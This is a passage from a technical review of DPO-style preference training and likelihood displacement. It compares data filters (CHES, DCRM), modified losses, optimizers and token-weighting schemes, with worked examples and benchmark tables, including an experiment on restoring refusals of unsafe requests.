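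A 50-token answer preferred over an 80-token one then scores 1,500, and the reverse scores −2,400.

The percentile experiment may therefore have sorted pairs largely by which answer was longer. That alone could produce the observed order, because longer answers tend to have longer gradients. Length may well be a real cause of displacement in these data. But if it is the main cause, developers could get most of the benefit by counting tokens. The comparison did not include a ranking by length difference, which would have tested this.

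Razin and colleagues filter data with a length-normalized score, which uses the average of each answer's hidden states instead of their sum. If the sums (2, 1) and (3, 1) came from answers of two and three tokens, the averages would be (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.33), and the score would drop from 2 to −0.08. The percentile experiment used the original score, so it doesn't show how well the normalized score predicts displacement.

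### What the score misses in near-copies

If two answers differ only in their last token, the model predicts every token from the same hidden states in both, so $H_w$ and $H_l$ are equal and CHES is 0. This is also true of all pairs of one-token answers. For example, "No" over "Never" and "Yes" over "No" both score 0, even though training on them moved probability to different words. For such pairs, any displacement must come from the output vectors, which CHES leaves out.

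A shared suffix causes a different problem. Its effect depends on how confidently the model predicts the suffix in each answer, which enters Theorem 3 only through the coefficients. In the two-word example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and identical hidden states of length 1, the coefficient is 0.06 between the two copies of a suffix token and 0.02 between the preferred copy and itself. The token's log-probability falls by exactly the difference, 0.04. Setting both coefficients to 1 removes this difference, so the score does not reflect the drop.

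CHES also depends on where the prompt ends, while the DPO loss does not. The pair with sums (2, 1) and (3, 1) has a score of 2. If the prompt ends earlier, so that both responses also include a shared prefix whose hidden states sum to (10, 0), the sums become (12, 1) and (13, 1) and the score rises to 12, though the training update is the same. Some increase is reasonable because the prefix's probability can change, but CHES counts this effect in full even though it is usually small.

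Pal and colleagues' result for controlled near-copies and the percentile result for chat data can therefore both be right. Training on a pair that differs by a few tokens may or may not lower the probability of the preferred answer, depending on where the difference falls and how confident the model is after that point. Neither edit distance nor CHES captures both factors.

### Filtering the refusal data

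Razin and colleagues also applied the length-normalized score to the data from the refusal experiment, in which DPO had made two chat models comply with more unsafe requests. They trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. For comparison, they added a likelihood term to the loss and trained on all the pairs, tuning the term's weight for the highest refusal rate.

| Training | Refusal rate | Preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
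|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | rose the most of the three | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering improved behavior more than the likelihood term did, but it did not stop displacement. With filtering, the preferred refusals still became much less likely, presumably in favor of other refusals, while the likelihood term made them more likely. So the preferred answers' log-probability was a poor guide to whether these models refused.

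Part of the filter's benefit may simply come from training less. Keeping 5% of about 370 pairs leaves 18 or 19, less than a single batch of 32, so one pass would amount to one update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Training on a random subset of the same size would have tested this. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with larger shares the refusal rate dropped again. Reduced training can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal rate rose above its starting level.

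The content of the selected pairs probably mattered too. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter favored the pairs that train the intended behavior. Developers could have used the judge model's labels to select these mixed pairs without computing hidden states.

Filtering can remove at least 85% of a dataset, and two groups object to it because it throws away useful information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the suspect pairs but don't apply a preference loss to them. They try small random changes to the model, check whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combine the results into an update. They pick out pairs whose two answers have similar likelihoods under the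 reference model, which is another definition of closeness.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' quality ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Smaller gaps produced worse models. But the model improved when they used DPO only on pairs with clear gaps and then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the rest. This makes sense if many close pairs contain two good answers, since a good answer is worth imitating even when the model learns little from the comparison.

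Pang and colleagues connect their result to the instability of training on nearly identical answers, but answers with similar ratings don't necessarily have similar text. Two equally good essays may not share a sentence. Answers with similar text can also differ greatly in quality, since a single wrong digit can make a correct solution wrong.

### Dividing quality by distance

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine quality and distance in one measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin. They reason that a pair teaches best when most of the difference between its answers is what makes one of them better. The measure is

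$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here $r$ is a reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the dispreferred one. Huang and Goyal define the two parts of the distance as $e$, the edit distance in tokens, and $p$, the absolute difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

With a reward margin of 0.04, the numerator of DCRM is 0.01. If the two answers differ in one token and their log-probabilities differ by 2, DCRM is $0.01/4=0.0025$. If they differ by 427 edits and their log-probabilities differ by 32, DCRM is about 0.00002. The same reward margin therefore gives the near-identical pair a DCRM 115 times as high.

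Training on irrelevant differences between answers can make a model worse. In one dataset, Huang and Goyal took every preferred answer from Gemma-2-9B and every rejected one from the weaker Mistral-7B. After DPO on these pairs, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat used more emojis and bold text, and its raw win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%.

Across the datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. Edit distance alone had a correlation of −0.51, so datasets with more similar answers tended to train better models. This seems to contradict Pal and colleagues, but the datasets also differed in where the answers came from. Pairs with small edit distances often came from a single model, sometimes the one being trained.

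In a stronger test, Huang and Goyal held the source fixed. They sampled five answers per prompt from each source, then paired them once by the largest reward margin and once by the highest DCRM. They call the second method best-of-$N^2$ pairing.

| Model trained | Source of answers | Win rate, largest reward margin | Win rate, highest DCRM | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | itself | 22.4% | 22.4% | 427 to 370 |
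| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 17.4% | 526 to 410 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | itself | 22.8% | 24.8% | 434 to 356 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 21.7% | 526 to 339 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | itself | 27.0% | 28.1% | 229 to 197 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | Mistral-7B | 23.0% | 26.7% | 526 to 342 |

The gains were modest but consistent, and came despite smaller reward margins. Edit distance may contribute little. When Huang and Goyal dropped it from the formula for LLaMA-2's own answers, the win rate rose to 24.0%, though the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell. The reward margin was essential, since choosing the closest pair regardless of quality gave a win rate of only 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's 12.6%.

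### When the two recommendations conflict

CHES filtering and DCRM both reject pairs of similar answers of equal quality, such as two refusals, because the normalized CHES score is high and the reward margin is close to zero. Both also tend to reject pairs in which the dispreferred answer repeats the preferred one's content at greater length, because the extra length raises the original CHES score and the edit distance.

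DCRM and the normalized CHES score conflict when a pair consists of a correct solution and a copy with the wrong final number. DCRM is high because a single edit makes a large difference in quality. The normalized CHES score is close to 0, which is near the top of its range. If the average hidden states of the two answers have equal norms, the score cannot be positive, and it reaches 0 only when the averages are identical. A filter that keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores would therefore discard nearly every pair of this kind.

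The conflict is reversed for two unrelated answers of equal quality. CHES doesn't measure quality and may keep the pair, while DCRM ranks it low because there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

The experiments don't show which recommendation is right for near-copies. The pairs chosen by DCRM still differed by about 200 to 460 tokens on average, so a higher win rate from somewhat closer answers is weak evidence about answers that differ by one word. Huang and Goyal also measured how well the trained models answered, not whether the preferred answers lost probability, and a model's answers can improve in the same run that makes the preferred answers less likely. For pairs this close, a more informative check than either score is to take one small DPO step on a sample of them and see whether the preferred answers lose probability.

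## Losses that protect the preferred answer

Instead of filtering out risky pairs, developers can keep every pair and change the loss so that the preferred answer's probability holds steady or rises while the dispreferred answer's falls. Most such changes give the two answers unequal weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. A token in the shared prefix then has a net weight of $d_w-d_l$, which is zero in DPO. If the preferred answer has the larger weight, training also raises the probability of the shared prefix. The preferred answer's log-probability can therefore rise even if the model learns nothing about what makes that answer better.

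### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues, who linked displacement to small edit distances, proposed a loss called DPO-Positive, which Bielik's developers later adopted. It adds a penalty that applies only while the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues tabulate, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta M-\lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta(y_w))\big),$$

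where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, and training has lowered the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and the dispreferred answer's by 15. The margin is 10, so the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(1)=0.313$. The penalty subtracts $0.1\times5=0.5$ inside the sigmoid, which leaves 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.474. If training had instead raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowered the dispreferred answer's by 5, the margin would still be 10, but there would be no penalty and the loss would stay at 0.313.

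While the penalty is active, the preferred answer's weight is $\beta+\lambda$ instead of $\beta$, which here doubles it. In the earlier pair, the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred answers have squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. A DPO step changes their log-probabilities by −1 and −4, respectively. With the preferred weight doubled, the changes are +3 and +1, so the dispreferred answer also becomes more likely.

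That rise doesn't last, because the penalty disappears once the preferred answer is back at its reference probability. If the gradients stayed the same, one step with the penalty would make up for three without it. Over those four steps, the preferred answer would end where it began and the dispreferred one would fall by 11. DPO-Positive therefore keeps the preferred answer near its reference probability but gives it no extra push above that level.

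The penalty can outweigh the interference from a shared suffix but does not remove it, so a long enough suffix can still cancel the gain at the deciding word. In the two-word example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, doubling the preferred weight reduces the fall at each preferred suffix token from 0.04 under DPO to 0.02 and raises the gain at the deciding word from 1 to 1.5. Cancelling the gain therefore takes 75 suffix tokens instead of 25.

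### An added likelihood term

CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF add a likelihood term for the preferred answer. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, this term stays active even when the preferred answer is more probable than it was under the reference model. In the example, a term that doubles the preferred answer's weight would keep raising the probability of both answers as long as their gradients stayed the same.

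*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the usual decline in the probability of preferred answers was largely absent when a length-normalized DPO loss included a term to protect them. The study had no comparison run without the term, so the decline might not have occurred even without it. The refusal experiment did include such a comparison, so it is better evidence that the term works.

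A likelihood term repairs one direct effect of overlap, because it raises the probability of the correct shared-prefix tokens, which get no signal from DPO. But it applies to shared and differing tokens alike, so if a 200-token answer differs from its partner in one token, the term also trains the model on the other 199.

### Normalized gradients

Too little weight on the preferred answer lets both answers fall, and too much makes both rise. Yuan and colleagues propose setting the ratio of the weights to $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$, the dispreferred gradient's length divided by the preferred one's. This is the same as scaling both gradients to length 1 before subtracting them:

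$$\frac{g_w}{\lVert g_w\rVert}-\frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert}.$$

In the example the lengths are 2 and 3, so the ratio is 1.5. With a weight of 1 on the dispreferred answer, the preferred answer changes by $1.5\times4-5=+1$ and the dispreferred one by $1.5\times5-9=-1.5$.

With normalized gradients, a small step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to $\lVert g_w\rVert(1-\cos)$ and the dispreferred answer's in proportion to $-\lVert g_l\rVert(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The step therefore never lowers the preferred answer's probability or raises the dispreferred answer's, and it separates the two whenever their gradients point in different directions.

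Yuan and colleagues did not test the method. It requires a separate gradient for each answer in each pair, whereas ordinary training computes only the combined gradient for a batch. The guarantee also covers only how a training step on one pair affects that same pair, so training on other pairs can still lower the probability of its preferred answer.

A long shared prefix weakens the guarantee further. Adding the earlier prefix, whose squared gradient norm is 100, to the example pair makes the gradients nearly equal in length, at 10.2 and 10.4, so the ratio of the weights drops from 1.5 to 1.02.

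| Method | Shared prefix | Rest of preferred answer | Rest of dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Normalized gradients | +2.4 | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| Normalized gradients, prefix moved into the prompt | 0 | +1 | −1.5 |

In the middle row, the preferred answer as a whole gains 1.5, as the guarantee requires. But the gain comes from the prefix, and the part that distinguishes the preferred answer still loses probability. Normalizing after moving the prefix into the prompt avoids this.

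### DPO-Shift

Yang and colleagues use a simpler way to change the ratio. Their loss, DPO-Shift, multiplies the dispreferred answer's term by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)-f\beta\Delta(y_l)\big).$$

In the example, the preferred answer changes by $4-5f$ and the dispreferred one by $5-9f$. The preferred answer rises while the dispreferred one falls if $f$ is between about 0.56 and 0.8. At $f=0.95$ both still fall, by 0.75 and 3.55, and the margin grows by 2.8 instead of 3. Yang and colleagues prove the general form of this trade-off. Compared with a DPO step, the preferred answer gains in proportion to $1-f$ and to the inner product of the gradients, and the margin usually grows less. When the inner product is negative, the formula gives a factor above 1, but the inner product was positive for most of their pairs. When they tried $f=1.05$ on the whole dataset,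 Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

On UltraFeedback, DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95 made preferred answers in the test set more likely than DPO did. Their perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, was 4.5 after DPO-Shift and 19.0 after DPO, so that mean was about 4.2 times as high after DPO-Shift.

The answers the models wrote did not improve to match. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with $f=0.95$ and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Other settings did better, such as $f=0.9$, which scored 6.74 on Llama. But Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, and with that many attempts some should win by luck. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a broader comparison by Li (2026), in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed DPO after a correction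 for the number of comparisons.

DPO-Shift was designed to address similarity between the preferred and rejected answers, but it uses the same factor for every pair, whether the answers share one token or nearly all of them. It reduces the effect of a positive inner product but doesn't change what makes the inner product positive.

### ACPO: a factor that adapts to the pair

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the factor depend on how far training has already separated the answers. They work with models that answer questions about images, where a correct and an incorrect answer often name many of the same objects. They worry that lowering the probability of the incorrect answer also makes the model less confident about the objects that answer named correctly.

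Write $R(y)=\beta\Delta(y)$ for an answer's reward. ACPO sets a target that grows with length, $\tau=\delta(|y_w|+|y_l|)$, and multiplies the dispreferred reward by

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{R(y_w)-\tau}{R(y_l)}.$$

Training treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant, and the experiments limited it to between 0.3 and 0.95. With $\delta=0.1$, the target gap for two 50-token answers is 10. If the rewards are 2 and −8, the gap equals the target, so the formula gives 1, which is capped at 0.95. If the dispreferred reward drops to −16, $\hat\alpha$ becomes 0.5.

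For long answers, though, this adjustment comes too late to matter much. Whenever $\hat\alpha$ is between its limits, the value inside the sigmoid equals the target $\tau$. At a target of 10, the factor that scales the whole update is $\sigma(-10)$, or 0.000045, so the update is close to zero and rebalancing it has little effect. With two five-token answers, the target is 1 and the factor is 0.27, so the adjustment can matter. Before a pair reaches its target, ACPO is the same as DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$ as long as the dispreferred reward is negative. If that reward is positive, as it can be early in training, $\hat\alpha$ usually drops to 0.3, which strongly favors the preferred answer.

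Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models on about 320,000 pairs from a private dataset. With DPO, the preferred reward rose and then fell back to about +2, while the dispreferred reward reached −25. With ACPO, the two rewards ended near +10 and −20. Because the preferred reward under DPO ended above zero, the preferred answers were still more likely than before training. DPO therefore lost some of its earlier gains but did not cause likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

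The next table gives scores on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

| Training | InternVL3 14B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

For the larger model, a constant factor achieved nearly the same result. For the smaller one, ACPO's changing factor seems to have helped.

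Overlap between answers motivated ACPO, but the experiments did not vary the amount of overlap. Some dispreferred answers in the dataset continue a truncated copy of the preferred answer, so both answers in those pairs start with the same text. DPO gives this shared prefix no net weight, while ACPO raises its probability with a net weight of 0.05 to 0.7. The higher reward for preferred answers under ACPO may therefore come partly from openings that the dispreferred answers share.

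### Changing the penalty behind the loss

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause of displacement in DPO's derivation, which starts from a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let $t$ be an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. The penalty adds up $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t)$ over all possible answers, where $f$ is called the generating function (and is unrelated to the factor in DPO-Shift). Each suitable choice of $f$ leads to its own loss,

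$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big),$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. DPO uses $f(t)=t\log t$.

This function is zero at $t=1$, where the probability is unchanged, but reaches its minimum at $t=1/e\approx0.368$, so a single answer's penalty is lowest after it has lost 63% of its probability. Summed over all possible answers, the penalty is still lowest when no probability moves, because any probability one answer loses goes to others, which then add to the penalty. But the loss on a pair includes only two answers. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to the same loss. Under this shorter penalty, probability that moves to an unseen answer adds nothing to the penalty. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward, the best solution reduces both answers in the pair to at most 36.8% of their old probability.

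The proof shows that DPO's loss is compatible with displacement, not that displacement must occur, because the full penalty leads to the same loss. Moving the minimum to $t=1$ or higher removes this incentive. Pipano and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

| Loss | Generating function $f(t)$ | Minimum at | Derivative $f'(t)$ |
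|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | 0.368 | $\log t+1$ |
| chi-PO | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2+t\log t$ | 0.567 | $t+\log t$ |
| SquaredPO | $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ | 1 | $(\log t)/t$ |

The chi-PO loss comes from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), and Pipano and colleagues proposed SquaredPO themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four passes and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's.

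| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | chi-PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from repeated training, but its summaries were hardly better than the untrained model's. It still lowered the likelihood of preferred answers, though by much less than DPO did. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass continued to do so in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

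SquaredPO's benefit may come less from the position of its minimum than from stopping early. SquaredPO is equivalent to DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each answer, equal to $\beta/t$. Pipano and colleagues argue that this protects a preferred answer because its $\beta$ grows as its probability falls. But the dispreferred answer's $\beta$ also grows, usually by more. At their setting of $\beta=0.01$, if the preferred answer is unchanged and the dispreferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 5, the value inside the sigmoid is 7.4 and training on the pair has almost stopped. DPO with the same $\beta$ would need a margin of about 740 to reach that point. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$, which also stops sooner, would have shown how much of the benefit comes from stopping early.

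The theory does not involve the similarity of the two answers, and SquaredPO can make the problem worse when they share a prefix. An answer's weight in the SquaredPO gradient is proportional to $(1-\Delta)\,e^{-\Delta}$. If $\Delta$ is 0 for the preferred answer and $-2$ for the dispreferred one, their weights are 1 and 22, so training pushes the shared prefix down. With chi-PO, an answer's weight is proportional to $1+t$. The weights in the same case are 2 and 1.14, so training pushes the shared prefix up.

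### Changing how the model takes a step

Luo and colleagues change the optimizer instead of the DPO loss to counteract the squeezing effect. Their method is based on sharpness-aware minimization, which favors parameters whose neighbors also have a low loss. For each update, it moves the parameters a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters.

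The standard version needs a second run through the network and nearly doubles the training time. Luo and colleagues move only the last layer, which holds 1.8% of the parameters in Mistral 7B. In their timing test with Pythia 2.8B, this added 2–3% to the training time. For Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 13.1% to 13.9%.

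The distance $\rho$ needs tuning. After ordinary DPO, Pythia's dialogue answers beat the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 72.3% with $\rho=10^{-4}$ but fell to 65.5% with $\rho=10^{-2}$.

They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT.

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
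| DPO with the new optimizer | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on half the pairs, filtered by CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Here DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts by only 3.5 points, whereas Razin and colleagues saw a drop of more than 25 points, so the optimizer had a much smaller problem to correct. The test percentages are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, which would make the optimizer's improvement over DPO alone three prompts. Combining the optimizer with filtering had a larger effect, which suggests that the two methods address different problems. The theory behind the optimizer treats each prediction separately and has no term for text that the answers share, so the optimizer can only reduce the damage from that text.

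### Testing changes before making them

ComPO, by Chen and colleagues, trains on suspect pairs by testing random changes to the model instead of using a preference loss. A pair is suspect if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers differ by at most 3. ComPO first runs DPO on the remaining pairs. Then, for each update on the suspect pairs, it tests 1,600 to 1,800 changes to the last layer. A change passes if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. ComPO moves the model towards the changes that pass and away from those that fail, but skips the update if 20% or fewer pass.

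| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 24.1% | 32.6% |
| DPO without the suspect pairs | 23.9% | 32.9% |
| The same, then ComPO on 100 suspect pairs | 26.2% | 35.8% |

These are length-controlled win rates. On Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, Mistral's score fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5% with ComPO, possibly because its answers were shorter.

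The gains probably don't come from undoing displacement. Leaving out the suspect pairs barely changed DPO's results, so those pairs can't have done much harm. In a further test on Mistral with more random changes, ComPO reached about the same AlpacaEval score whether the earlier DPO training had included the suspect pairs (27.0%) or not (27.1%). The direct effect on a pair was also tiny. In one trial with Llama, the preferred answer's log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the dispreferred one's fell from −47.41 to −47.52.

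ComPO selects pairs whose answers have nearly equal log-probabilities, which unrelated answers can also have, but overlap does affect its test. If the two answers' probabilities moved independently, about a quarter of random changes would pass. In near-copies, a random change usually moves the shared text's probability in the same direction in both answers, so far fewer should pass. For ten suspect pairs from UltraFeedback, the average number of changes that passed ranged from 242 to 591 out of 1,600, and three pairs were below the 20% limit. ComPO may therefore protect the preferred answer in near-identical pairs mainly by skipping them.

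## Giving shared tokens less weight

Losses such as DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift change the weight of a whole answer, so a deciding word and the commas around it gain or lose weight together. Other methods weight each token separately to keep the training signal on the tokens that make one answer better than the other.

### Gradient dilution

Gradient dilution spreads the training signal over tokens that don't affect which answer is better. If a loss divides by length, a token that makes a 200-token answer better or worse gets only 1/200 of the total weight. Plain DPO sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, so that token's gradient has the same coefficient however long the answer is.

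In DPO, dilution acts through the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$, where $M$ is the margin. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the deciding word has added 2 to the margin, which by itself gives a factor of 0.45. If 100 other tokens that differ only in style have each added 0.2, the margin is 22 and the factor is 0.10. The training signal on the deciding word is then 4.5 times weaker, although the model has learned no more about that word.

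Tokens in a shared prefix don't dilute the training signal in DPO because they cancel out of the margin, but tokens in a shared suffix can dilute it and also work against the preferred answer.

### A weight for each token

Let $\delta_i(y)$ be the log-probability of an answer's $i$-th token under the model in training minus the same quantity under the reference model, so that $\Delta(y)$ is the sum of these terms. Token-weighted DPO replaces the margin with

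$$M_{a,b}=\sum_i a_i\,\delta_i(y_w)-\sum_j b_j\,\delta_j(y_l),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the weights of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. With fixed weights, each token's gradient is multiplied by its weight, and the factor in front becomes $\sigma(-\beta M_{a,b})$. A token with weight zero still serves as context for later tokens.

A shared-prefix token contributes $(a_i-b_i)\,\delta_i$ to this margin, so it cancels only if its two copies have equal weights. Whether they do depends on how a method chooses the weights:

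- Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, train a small network to set them.
- Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), give a token little weight if the other answer contains a similar one.
- Saini and colleagues drop the most frequent tokens, a method they call ADPO.
- Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compare gradients, and change the weights in the dispreferred answer only.

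| Method | Weight of a shared-prefix token, preferred copy | Dispreferred copy | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparsePO | set by the network | the same | 0 |
| AAO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADPO | 0 or 1 | the same | 0 |
| GAW-PO | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | +0.27 to +0.73 |

With GAW-PO, the shared tokens therefore no longer cancel. Suppose two 200-token answers differ only in their last token. With a net weight of about 0.5 on each of the other 199, training mostly teaches the model to imitate the text that both answers share. If each of those tokens gains 0.1 in log-probability, the weighted margin grows by about 10. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor that scales the gradient then drops from 0.5 to 0.27 before the model has learned to tell the answers apart. Moving the shared prefix into the prompt avoids this.

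### Learned masks

Yuan and colleagues suggest learning which tokens to compare. Their proposed loss multiplies each token's term by 0 or 1 and adds a penalty for every token it keeps. They present it as a possible design and report no results for it.

A learned mask can lower the loss without improving the model. If a separate network masks each answer, training can keep a shared-prefix token in the preferred answer when its probability has risen and drop the same token from the dispreferred answer. The margin then widens even though the model has learned nothing about how the answers differ. SparsePO uses one network for both answers, which rules out this shortcut for the prefix. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate networks, but they overfitted.

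The method uses a network that takes the reference model's hidden states as input and can set a token's weight to exactly zero. It also weights each token's penalty for moving away from the reference model. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, the mask on the preference terms at first removed about 80% of tokens and later as few as 20%. For code it removed far fewer, which makes sense because almost any token can break a program.

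A variant called MaPO takes its token weights directly from the reference model's activations and standardizes them over the whole answer. A prefix token's weight then depends on the text after it, so the shared prefix no longer cancels exactly between the two answers.

SparsePO's results were mixed. Before preference training, Pythia 1.4B averaged 7.22 on a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. After training on comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, its average fell to 6.65 with SparsePO and 5.74 with DPO. On a set of Python problems, StarCoder-1B solved 64.8% within 100 attempts after SparsePO and 62.4% after DPO, but with a single attempt it solved 20.9% after SparsePO and 21.4% after DPO.

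### Matching tokens by their embeddings

AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the model takes any context into account. For each token, it finds the most similar token in the other answer and scales that similarity to a number $S$ between 0 and 1. (The scaling formula in the paper gives 1 for every token. The text describes a different one, which scales over all pairs of tokens.) The weight is then

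$$\begin{cases}(1-S)^2 & \text{if } S>a,\\ 1 & \text{if } b\le S\le a,\\ 1+S & \text{if } S<b,\end{cases}$$

where a small network learns the thresholds $a$ and $b$.

With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, an exact match has a weight of 0, a token with $S=0.61$ has a weight of 0.15, and a token with $S=0.59$ has a weight of 1. Below the lower threshold, a token with $S=0.29$ has a weight of 1.29 but a token with $S=0$ has a weight of only 1, which is odd for a method meant to emphasize what is distinctive about each answer.

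Because exact matches have no weight, AAO removes the shared suffix from the loss. In the sentiment pair, only "positive" and "negative" remain in the loss. But words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, since they occur in similar sentences. If $S$ were 0.7 for these two, each would have a weight of only 0.09.

Li and colleagues report that AAO has a win rate of 41.0% on Arena-Hard with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 26.0% for DPO and 25.4% for DPO with random weights. These are large gains, but AAO also adds a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer's log-probability, which could account for some of them. When Dutulescu and colleagues ran AAO with fixed thresholds instead of learned ones, it averaged 40.5% on their benchmarks, slightly below DPO's 41.0%. Their benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge, so both results may be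 right.

### Dropping the most frequent tokens

ADPO chooses which tokens to ignore by how common they are, without comparing the two answers in a pair. It counts the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and gives zero weight to every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the text. For Llama 3, this removes about 50 types, such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks.

Saini and colleagues justify this with an audit of HH-RLHF, the dataset of human comparisons in which they measured shared tokens. In its answers, 69 token types account for 85.9% of the shared tokens and 55.1% of all tokens. These types also differ less in frequency between preferred and dispreferred answers than other types do.

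Common words appear in both answers whatever the topic, so a better test compares frequent types with random ones that cover the same amount of text. On pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, 52 frequent types made up 37.6% of all tokens but 49.0% of shared tokens. Random types covering the same amount of text made up 37.5% of shared tokens on average, so the frequent types are overrepresented in the overlap by about 30%.

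To see whether frequent words affect human preferences, the researchers deleted tokens from answers and had a reward model choose between the edited versions.

| Text given to the reward model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 67.8% |
| Without the frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Without the same number of random tokens | 56.7% |
| Only the frequent tokens | 51.7% |

Frequent tokens carry less information than average, but deleting them still lowered performance by 6.4 percentage points. Some of that loss may have occurred because the deletions broke sentences, a problem ADPO avoids by leaving the text intact.

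Saini and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the preferred and dispreferred gradients at checkpoints from a DPO run, with and without the frequent tokens. Dropping those tokens lowered the average cosine at every checkpoint. But a lower cosine does not guarantee a better update, because the update also depends on the lengths of the gradients, which change when tokens are dropped. Removing a shared prefix, for example, lowers the cosine without changing the DPO update.

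In full training runs, ADPO did somewhat better than DPO and SparsePO.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SparsePO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 49.7% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.43 | 8.46 | 8.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 50.4% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 34.9% | 35.4% | 36.5% |
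| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.66 | 7.80 | 7.89 |

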